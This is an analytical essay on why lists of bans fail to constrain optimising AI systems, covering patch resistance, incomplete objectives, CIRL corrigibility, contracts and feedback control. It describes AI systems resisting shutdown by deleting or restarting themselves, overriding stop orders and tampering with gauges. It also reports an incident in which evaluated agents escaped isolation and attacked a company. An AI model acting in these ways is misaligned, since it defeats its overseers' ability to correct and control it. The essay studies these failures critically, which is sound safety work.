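The program keeps the gates shut. The operators ban closed gates in April, so it releases 1 unit. They require a release of at least 20 units, so it pumps the water back. They ban pumping, so it lets the farms divert the water. The fish can spawn only after a fourth ban, on diversions. Each ban works as written, but the first three don't protect the fish, because the program chooses an acceptable plan only when no harmful plan with a higher score is left. If a program picked a plan at random, each ban would reduce its chance of stopping the fish from spawning, from 80 per cent to 75, 67, 50 and then zero.

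Yudkowsky expects this problem only under three conditions. The program must choose plans by their results, so that blocking one route to a high score leaves the others attractive. There must also be too many similar plans for the designer to check. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight does the same job. Finally, the designer must be unable to define a good result exactly. Nobody can list the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of bans, because the rules define checkmate. "Poisonous" is harder to define, because it covers an extremely complicated set of molecules.

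Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons why simple bans keep failing. First, the program's goal may give it a reason to get round them. A program that can rewrite its own code, and that achieves more if it keeps running, might delete its shutdown function. If its designers penalise deletion, it might write a function that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalise restarting, it might build a second program to carry on its work. Second, people's values are complicated. A program told to make people smile might propose fixing their lips in place with metal pins. If the designers change the goal to pleasure, it might propose heroin, and if they exclude drugs, it might propose a genetic modification that makes the body produce its own opiates.

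A long series of patches can also mean that the designer is using the wrong tools. Arbital describes how researchers once tried to write logical rules for inferences such as "the alarm is ringing, so there is probably a burglar, unless there was an earthquake". They needed more and more special cases, until causal models gave them a general method. According to Arbital, human values probably don't have a similarly simple core, because getting one aspect of them right doesn't settle the others.

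### Eurisko and the rule changes

These examples are imaginary, but something similar happened in a fleet wargame tournament in the early 1980s. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko. The rules required every player to hold back a certain share of the fleet's tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko evaluated using warships for this purpose. A moderately damaged ship in the front line could then swap places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation, near the end of a nearly drawn battle.

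The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer swap places so quickly. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

This is better evidence than a thought experiment, because real organisers were trying to block a real strategy. It also shows a problem beyond the one Yudkowsky described. Having a ship sink itself became useful because of how the new rules combined with the old ones, and it doesn't closely resemble the exchange. But this is a single case, Lenat worked on the designs alongside the program, and the organisers of a game have less reason than a dam's operators to test new rules before using them.

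### Could a system learn the pattern behind the bans?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested treating bans as examples to learn from. In his illustration, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase while rushing through its work. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so next time it breaks a blue one, and after that a red one. They could have the robot work out what the bans have in common instead of banning each colour in turn. Even the first ban requires some generalising, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that a wide enough range of bans might let a system infer quite different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He left open whether this would work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

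Learning of this kind works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The operators' four bans are a less clear case, because they fit both "let a flood reach the spawning beds" and "keep the gauge at the beds reading high in April". If the program has learned the rule about the gauge, it will narrow the channel beside the gauge once it finds that doing so raises the reading and saves water.

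Another ban helps only if it separates the two rules, and the operators would have to think of the difference to choose such a ban. The program can help them find it if they show it many new plans, ask which ones the rule forbids, and look for answers that surprise them. It makes sense to do this while the program is still too weak to cause much harm.

### Why greater capability makes the list harder to write

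A more capable program can search through many more plans, including longer ones. Some of the extra plans will be harmful and score higher than the best acceptable plan. If the operators' list has a 99 per cent chance of including each such plan, independently of the others, the chance that it includes them all is about 90 per cent for 10 plans, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues more generally that predicting the behaviour of a sufficiently intelligent system is impossible. It reasons that an intelligent agent acts on a model of its surroundings, and that a more intelligent agent has a better model. Predicting the agent's actions requires capturing that model, which an observer with a worse model can't do. The conclusion is too strong, because an observer may need only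 a small part of the model. For example, a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict that it will win.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety doesn't require predicting every action. People only need to know whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. But they suspect that even this is impossible for a highly intelligent system, for the following reasons:

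1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system, so an intelligent system could apply the method to itself.
3. The system would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the first step. So no such method exists.

The third step fails because predicting that a decision will be safe takes much less information than predicting the decision itself. A dam's program may have to finish its calculations to determine how much water it will release, but it can determine beforehand that the release won't exceed 10 units a day, because a mechanical stop limits it. Similarly, someone who hasn't decided what to cook for dinner can be sure they won't decide to poison the guests.

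In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI communicated with one another and attacked an outside company, although the evaluation's designers had meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both appeared in August. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. The incident shows that the designers' assumptions didn't cover every case that mattered. A single incident can't show how often such assumptions fail, or that a more careful list would have failed too. Nor does it show by itself whether the designers had overlooked this possibility or believed that they had prevented it.

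### Broad prohibitions

A ban can cover actions that nobody has imagined if it forbids a result instead of a method. The rule "At least 20 units must flow over the spawning beds in April" excludes all four of the harmful plans and any other that would leave the beds too dry. The calculation for 1,000 plans doesn't apply to such a ban, because it was based on the assumption that the list could miss each plan separately. The formal safety specifications that a verifier uses are bans of this kind.

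But someone still has to think of the result. The operators also need a way to measure it that the program can't interfere with, and a way to predict whether a plan will cause it. The ban may also forbid too much. In a severe drought, the town might need those 20 units for drinking water.

Yudkowsky would prefer to list what is allowed instead, so that the program can use only kinds of plan that people have actively approved. This rules out every unforeseen action by default, including useful new ideas, and finding those is one of the main reasons to build a capable optimiser. Approved actions can also have unexpected effects in combination, as happened when Eurisko used an exchange that the rules explicitly allowed.

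A list of bans needs to cover only the harmful plans that score higher than the best acceptable one, so the operators can shorten the list by raising the scores of acceptable plans. If successful spawning counts as 25 units, the flood that reaches the beds scores 105, which is the highest score in the table even with no bans.

### What happens to values that the objective leaves out

Adding a bonus for the fish works only if someone thinks to include it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, indefinitely optimising an objective that omits some of what people value leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes for them overall.

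In their model, a state $s$ of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, $b_i$. The system gets a proxy objective that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. It then improves its score as far as possible. If it settles at a state $s^*$, then

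$$s^*_k = b_k$$

for every attribute $k$ that the objective leaves out. Otherwise the system could give up a little of that attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that counts.

For example, an operator can divide 100 units of water between irrigation and the spring flood. People's utility is the square root of the irrigation water plus the square root of the flood water, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The program's objective includes only irrigation.

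| Irrigation | Spring flood | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The program starts from 20 units of irrigation, and its first changes are improvements. After 50 units, each further change does more harm than good, and the program stops only when there is no flood left. The theorem doesn't imply that people always end up worse off. If all the water had gone to the flood at the start, their utility would have been 10 both before and after the program's changes.

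The loss in this example is limited because a flood can't be smaller than nothing. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Take any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the set of states

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

If this set is compact for every $u$, which roughly means that any extreme enough state is either impossible or worse than $u$, then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is because the system can exceed the highest proxy score in the set by giving up some of the omitted attribute. The resulting state can't be in the set, so its utility is below $u$, and so is the utility of every state that scores at least as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse. If the set isn't compact for some $u$, the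 system can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without utility staying below $u$.

The model assumes that giving up some of one attribute always leaves more resources for the others, but real attributes can depend on each other. If the fish eat the weeds that clog the irrigation canals, a program that optimises only for irrigation would do better by keeping some fish alive, but only as many as the canals need.

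The theorems also assume that the system optimises its objective fully. A weak program that could get no further than 50 units of irrigation would have benefited people. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* therefore argues that a more capable system needs a more accurate objective, because it is more likely to go past the point where its objective and people's utility diverge.

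Finally, the model assumes that nobody revises the objective and that nothing stops the system from changing attributes the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system keeps all the omitted attributes constant, an objective that values the others correctly can't mislead it. This amounts to a ban on changing anything the designer hasn't mentioned. They think such a ban would be hard to implement because the set of omitted attributes is presumably large and unknown.

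A trained system might not pursue the objective its designers gave it, even if that objective is complete. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its designers think it has learned to solve mazes, but it may have learned to prefer red ground. They find out only when it gets some red paint and starts covering the floor. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise notes that an incomplete or inaccurate goal is most likely to cause trouble in situations the designers didn't consider.

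### When a system is unsure what people value

Designers who can't state their values fully could build a system that is uncertain about them. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does. An order to stop is then evidence that stopping is better, so the system has a reason to obey.

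Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how this can fail. In his example, a plan is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to a person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. Stopping is worth 0. A programming error has a 10 per cent chance of turning the minus sign into a plus, which would make the system value the plan at 2 or 54.

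Now suppose that the error has occurred and $\theta$ is 1. The person orders the system to stop. The system can learn only about $\theta$ from the order, and the plan looks better than stopping whatever $\theta$ is, so the system carries on and the person loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases, so the average loss is 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so it would be better not to use the system at all.

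Carey's example has a mistake in the reward function, but he says that with a trivial change to the example, a mistaken prior would cause the same problem. In the reservoir case, suppose the program assigns equal probability to its plan being worth 10 or 2 to the operator, because its hypotheses leave out the possibility that she cares about fish. The plan is actually worth −50 to her, and she orders the program to stop. The program is designed to treat one order in 200 as a mistake. Since both of its hypotheses favour the plan, it infers that this order is a mistake.

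If the program had given the truth even a 1 per cent chance, the order would have raised that chance to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.995}{0.01 \times 0.995 + 0.99 \times 0.005} \approx 0.67.$$

The plan would then have an expected value of about −31, and the program would stop. With a prior of zero, no number of orders can change its estimate. So uncertainty about values makes a system responsive to correction only if the true values are among those it considers. Carey concludes that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable.

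People sometimes give bad orders, and a system with a correct model could help by ignoring them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this is a benefit or a flaw. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a CIRL system will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. The second fails if an operator has just seen dead fish that the program's sensors missed.

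Carey would rather have a small, verified part of the code carry out every shutdown order. In his example, the person can then ask for a safe alternative worth 1, and shut the system down if it starts the risky plan instead. This earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works, it will, which brings back the loss of 50.

### Incomplete contracts

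Employers can't foresee everything either. Economists call an agreement that specifies the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world a *complete contingent contract*. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to a reward function that is correct everywhere, and argues that both are routinely impossible to write. People drafting a contract may not think of every circumstance, may find it too expensive to describe them all, or may know that a court couldn't verify what happened. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

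Adding more terms can make a contract worse. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what is hard to measure. Paying teachers by their students' test scores, for example, encourages them to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if nobody can measure the health of the river, a dam's operators might do better to reward the program less strongly for irrigation.

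Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more interested in why incomplete contracts usually work. A robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room would knock over a vase that appeared in its path. A human worker with the same written contract would walk round it. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract. She also knows that if she broke the vase, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and she might feel guilty.

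Programming in a fixed set of customs won't solve the problem, because it would be as hard as writing a complete contract. An instruction to disturb as little as possible won't work either. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult human norms in each new situation, as the worker does.

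Language models have since learned much about such norms, and a robot that uses one could probably tell you that it shouldn't break the vase. This helps in unforeseen situations because nobody has to list vases in advance. But the worker also has something to lose, and a system that can state a norm won't necessarily follow it when its objective rewards something else.

### Do unforeseen events have to matter?

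Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people may be able to write a perfectly good contract even if they can't describe what will happen. Suppose a seller is to supply one item next year. The right item will be worth $100 to the buyer and any other item nothing, but neither of them can say yet what it will be. They can agree that the seller will propose an item next year, and that the buyer will either accept it for $100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller then has a reason to propose the right item, and they can divide the gains with a payment today.

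Their general result, the irrelevance theorem, is that under certain conditions, parties who can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs do just as well as if they could describe the physical possibilities in advance. The parties write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened.

The parties must then have a reason to be honest about their payoffs. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a scheme that gives them one. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 but claims to value it at $60, because the price rises with his valuation. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays the seller a fine and then chooses whether to buy the item for $80. Someone who valued it at $60 would refuse, so the buyer exposes his lie if he accepts. If he refuses, the challenge has failed and the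 seller pays twice the fine. When the fine is large enough, the buyer does best to tell the truth, and the seller does best to challenge only lies.

One objection is that the parties may renegotiate. The seller's fine has to go to a third party, since otherwise the buyer could refuse the item just to collect the fine. But just before the seller pays, both would gain by cancelling the fine and sharing the money. A buyer who expects a share may refuse the item even after lying, so the threat of a challenge no longer keeps him honest. Maskin reports that in models by Ilya Segal and by Oliver Hart and John Moore, parties who can't rule out renegotiation do no better with such a scheme than with no contract.

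Maskin and Tirole reply that determined parties could find ways to commit not to renegotiate. Maskin adds that if the parties dislike risk, the scheme can work even without such a commitment. Instead of paying a fixed fine, a seller whose challenge fails must bet a large sum against the buyer on a coin toss. This deters a cautious seller from making false challenges. The buyer gains nothing from the bet on average, so it gives him no reason to make a valid challenge fail.

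One of the theorem's conditions is that the contract treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's payoff from the choices still open. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose product comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but paying only for blue products would reward his effort exactly. If nobody foresees the colours, his pay has to depend on quality, which depends partly on luck. Similarly, a log file entry might be evidence that a program has tampered with a gauge, but supervisors who haven't thought of such entries can't make the program's rewards depend on them.

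The operator can write a contract of this kind without having thought of the fish, but she needs probabilities for what she might gain or lose from the options she will have, even if she can't describe them yet. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people. Economists have extended the theorem to parties who know different things when they trade, as long as they knew the same things when they signed. That condition isn't met if the program understands the river much better than the operator does.

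She and the program also have to fill in the details before anyone acts. If she realises only after the fish have died that they matter to her, it is too late to include them in her stated payoff. If she can't judge the program's plans, she can't challenge what it claims about them. The fines deter the program only if paying them takes away something it values.

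## How much can feedback, caution and revision replace foresight?

The reservoir's operator wouldn't have to think of the fish in advance if she could see that they weren't spawning and change the water releases before the season ended. Many control systems work this way. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without an internal description of its surroundings.

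Learning by trial can also do almost as well as perfect foresight. Suppose a new gate has ten settings and the operator doesn't know which one suits the farms. If each setting always gives the same result, she can try each for a day and keep the best. Even if the other nine are worthless, she loses nine days' benefit, which is less than 1 per cent of a 1,000-day period. Her average regret per day, compared with knowing the best setting from the start, shrinks towards zero as the period lengthens.

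### The law of requisite variety

An operator who relies on correction needs enough different corrections. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) quantifies this with a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where they meet. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator who always makes the same response gets a different outcome from every disturbance.

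Suppose there are 16 kinds of flood and 4 gate settings. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it appears at most 4 times in the table. The regulator's strategy picks one entry from each of the 16 rows, so it must produce at least 16/4, or 4, different outcomes. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law is

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

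In bits, this is 4 − 2 = 2. The law gives only the minimum number of outcomes, and a less favourable table may leave the regulator with more. Ashby pointed out that no new device can get round the law, because it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table.

The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column often fails, usually to the regulator's advantage. A large reservoir may absorb several kinds of flood with the gates at the same setting. If each outcome can appear up to four times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes in the example falls from four to one. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, add a term for this passive buffering. The operator may also accept any of several outcomes that keep the water below the town's doorsteps.

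The law therefore allows a controller to be simpler than the thing it controls. A mechanical stop on the gates responds in the same way to every order from a scheduling program, and still limits the release. Ashby compared this kind of defence to a tortoise's shell, and contrasted it with a fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust differently. The fencer also has to work out a response to each new thrust the opponent invents.

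Nobody has to list the rows beforehand, since a rule like "release half" covers every water level. But the regulator can only respond to differences it can detect. If the operator's only instrument is a float switch that reads "high" or "low", she can make at most two different responses, so 16 floods will lead to at least 8 different outcomes.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) seemed to rule out control without a model. They measured a regulator's success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is low when nearly every case ends the same way. They proved that, of the regulators that make this entropy as low as possible, the simplest always responds in the same way to the same event in the system.

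Suppose an operator sometimes opens the gates in heavy rain, which keeps the water at its normal level, and sometimes leaves them shut, which makes it high. If normal levels are already more common overall, opening the gates more often in heavy rain makes the water level more consistent and so lowers its entropy. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each event. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

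Conant and Ashby called this mapping from events to responses a model of the system. They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators aren't models in this sense, but considered those unnecessarily complex. The mapping can also be trivial, assigning the same response to every event. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good results either, since the outcomes have zero entropy if an operator floods the town to the same depth every day.

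*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a replacement. It counts a regulator as good if there are some starting conditions from which the regulator and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently with its sensor readings. This covers many more systems, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and the model may again be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots can do their jobs with apparently no model.

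Conant and Ashby also thought that correcting errors was an inferior way to regulate. A cow generates more heat after its blood has cooled, but it can also sense cold air on its skin and warm itself before its blood cools. Correction alone can't keep the temperature perfectly constant, because it starts only after the temperature has changed. A small error hardly matters to the cow, though.

### What an agent with many goals must know

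Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that, unlike a thermostat, can pursue many different goals. They proved that if such an agent does well enough, anyone who can query it can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. It can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach the gate, turn the wheel, return to the office", or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

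Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for $n=51$ and 0.01 for $n=5{,}001$. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error for $n=51$ is still at most about 0.14.

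The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can turn a stiff wheel, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Its goal is to make 100 attempts, and its first action commits it to getting either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. When $r$ is small, a capable robot commits to "more than $r$". It switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches about 30, and the value of $r$ at which it switches reveals the probability of success. The robot never states a probability, and it may have no separate part that looks like a model.

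Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with longer records producing more capable agents, and repeated the training 10 times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that, at least in a small artificial world, the result doesn't depend on agents meeting the theorem's strict requirement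 for every goal.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. The proof covers agents that randomise only if they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate.

These results count strongly against Brooks's view for an agent that handles many long tasks. Such an agent has to learn how its environment behaves, even if it has no explicit model. The results don't count against feedback, because the agent may have learned all of this from trial and correction. It also needs to know much less than a list of futures, since the recovered model gives only the probable next state after each action.

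The model can also be inaccurate where the operator most needs it. Suppose an action causes a disaster with probability 0.0001. Even for a perfect agent with goals of 10,001 steps, the theorem permits an error of about 0.00014, which is larger than that probability, so the agent could treat the disaster as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers only environments in which no mistake is permanent.

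### When mistakes can't be undone

Trial and correction stop working if an agent can fall into a trap it can't escape. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. In world A, the left door leads to a garden worth 1 point a day for ever, and the right door leads to a pit worth nothing. In world B, the doors are swapped. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that would tell it which world it is in.

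| Choice | Daily regret in world A | Daily regret in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Left with probability $p$ | $1-p$ on average | $p$ on average |

Whatever $p$ is, the average regret is at least one half in one of the two worlds. This regret never shrinks, because the agent learns which door was right only when it is too late to use the information. The same argument applies to any learner, however much computing power it has, so no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment if traps are possible. A learner with a good prior can still do well in likely environments, but only by relying on knowledge it had before it started.

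The operator faces a choice like this if she wonders whether draining the reservoir quickly would make the hillside collapse. She can't find out by trying, but she may be able to ask a geologist, or lower the water a little and measure the slope. The second method works only if the hillside shows some warning sign before it collapses.

She can also decline to choose. Suppose the agent can stay outside both doors and earn 0.6 points a day. Its regret is then 0.4 in both worlds, which is lower than the expected regret of 0.5 from opening a door at random. It gives up the garden to avoid the pit. This kind of caution needs a safe alternative. If the reservoir is about to overflow, leaving the water where it is may be the most dangerous option.

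### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter showed how an agent could be cautious about dangers that nobody has listed. Their agent gives weights to many models of its environment and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then selects models, starting with the one with the most weight, until their total weight passes a chosen level, such as 99.9 per cent. It judges each policy by whichever of these models predicts the lowest reward for it, as in maxmin choice. If even its best policy looks worse than what it expects from a mentor, it can let the mentor act instead. The mentor may be a person or an older control system with a good record.

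Suppose the water has never been as low as 18 units. Alongside the true model of the valley, the agent considers a twin that makes the same predictions until the water first reaches 18 units and predicts no reward after that. Both models fit the past equally well, so no evidence can change the ratio between their weights until the water gets that low.

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.001 and its twin with 0.0001. Under Bayes' rule, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the true model's weight never falls to a hundredth of its starting value, or 0.00001. In that case, the twin's weight stays above 0.000001 for as long as the water stays higher than 18 units. If the agent discards only models whose weights add up to less than one in a million, it never discards the twin. It therefore expects no reward from any policy that would lower the water to 18 units, so it chooses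 another policy or asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter proved that by making an agent pessimistic enough, its designers can make the probability that it ever itself causes such an unprecedented event as low as they want. The designers don't have to think of the event, provided the agent's models include the twin. They also proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

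This addresses the problem of missing scenarios by replacing a list of dangers with a distinction between what has and hasn't happened before. But every day is unprecedented in some way, if only because of its date. The protection covers events with descriptions simple enough to have a reasonable starting weight, and covering more complicated events requires more pessimism. A more pessimistic agent asks for help for longer and rejects more policies that would have been harmless or useful, which can include policies that lead to unprecedented benefits, such as a cure for a disease.

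The guarantee doesn't restrain the mentor, who may be the first to drain the reservoir. It gives no special protection against harmful events that have already happened once, and it requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. No computer could run the agent in full, but engineers can copy its main features by having a system treat untested conditions as dangerous and hand those decisions to someone with more experience. The mentor then has to supply part of the foresight, and may not know whether 18 units is safe either.

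### Recognising that the model no longer fits

An agent can ask for help or revise its model only if it notices that something has changed. In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on AI systems that can handle new situations in open worlds. One result was HYDRA, a planning program by Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues, which they tested on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. HYDRA compares what its model predicted with what happened. When the gap becomes too large, it tries small changes to the model, such as a different strength of gravity, until its predictions fit what happens.

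This lets HYDRA recover quickly from some unannounced changes, but it searches only for repairs to the parts of its model that its designers allow it to alter. If none of those repairs matches the real change, HYDRA may notice that its predictions are failing without finding out why. This problem differs from discovering a missing action because the agent can see its errors but lacks the right explanation.

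Noticing a change also takes time. Suppose the errors in the operator's daily inflow forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A sudden rise of 3 units stands out almost at once. To see a rise of 0.5 units as clearly, she has to average the errors over 36 days. She could respond to smaller errors, but an alarm set at 3 units goes off by chance about once a year, and one set at 2 units would go off about 17 times.

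*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making the agent's confidence in its model part of the model itself. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has hardly ever been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. If a corridor is blocked, a language model could write a new model of the warehouse as a program, and the verifier could check it before the robot acts on it. This is a research agenda rather than a tested system. The approach depends on the robot recognising that the shortcut is unfamiliar, which is easier for a place it has rarely visited than for a familiar corridor where people have started to behave differently.

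### Robust decision making

Governments often have to act before they know which model is right, but they can revise their plans for decades afterwards. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described a method for this called *robust decision making*. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They want a plan that, compared with the alternatives, does reasonably well in most futures, not only in the worst one.

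RAND researchers used the method in a study of the Colorado River that the US Bureau of Reclamation completed in 2012. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. One kind of failure occurs if less than 75 million acre-feet of water (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) flows from the upper basin to the lower basin over ten years.

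Across 23,508 futures, the analysts found that the upper basin was vulnerable to this failure when two conditions held together. Flow averaged less than 13.8 million acre-feet a year over the whole period, compared with about 15 million in the past century, and less than 11.2 million in some eight-year period. The analysts then tested plans in which water managers would watch for a few warning signs, such as falling flows or lake levels, and add measures such as water conservation only when those signs appeared.

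Such a plan uses both foresight and feedback. The simulations show what to watch and how early to act, and the measurements show when that time has come. The method therefore works best when the warning comes before the damage, as it does with a drought that builds up over eight years. The method also has the same limits as the simulations. For example, the 23,508 simulated futures will not include one in which a state stops honouring the agreement to share the river unless someone adds it.

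### Can correction keep pace with self-sustaining machines?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that for one kind of technology, correction must eventually fail. They have in mind machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without any help from people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To keep such machinery safe, something has to sense its effects, predict where they will lead, compare the results with what people need, and correct them.
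2. Every component affects its surroundings in countless small ways. Tracking all the effects of one component takes many others, which have effects of their own. So the machinery can never track everything it does.
3. Some of the untracked effects happen to help the components that cause them to last longer or get copied more often. Those components become more common, even if nothing in the machinery aims at this.
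4. Machines can function at temperatures and pressures that would kill people. Over time, selection therefore changes the environment to suit the machines and makes it unliveable for humans.

They conclude that human extinction becomes certain if the machinery persists for long enough. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years.

The second step is true, but safety doesn't require tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring one temperature, even though the room contains about $10^{27}$ molecules of air. People could likewise monitor the air, water and temperatures they depend on, and correct harmful changes whichever component caused them. This reply is strong for conditions that people know they need and can measure, but weaker for slow damage to something whose importance nobody has recognised.

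Critics also dispute the third step. Machinery that aimed to keep people alive, and was intelligent enough to notice the drift, could deliberately prevent it. It could also stop altered components from spreading. For example, if each program had a 256-bit checksum, a random change would have about one chance in $10^{77}$ of going unnoticed. Landry and Ellen answer that no correction system can cover all the effects of machinery on a complicated world. Checksums, for instance, protect only stored code. They can't detect whether unchanged code has new effects in a changed environment, or whether something the machinery has learned is harmful. But deliberate correction would still counteract selection, and Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't establish that selection must be stronger.

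Extinction can remain unlikely even if the yearly risk never reaches zero, as long as that risk falls fast enough. A constant 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an uncorrectable failure adds up to about 39 per cent over 500 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, the total risk over all future time is about 10 per cent. Landry and Ellen give reasons to expect some risk every year, but they don't show that it can't keep falling.
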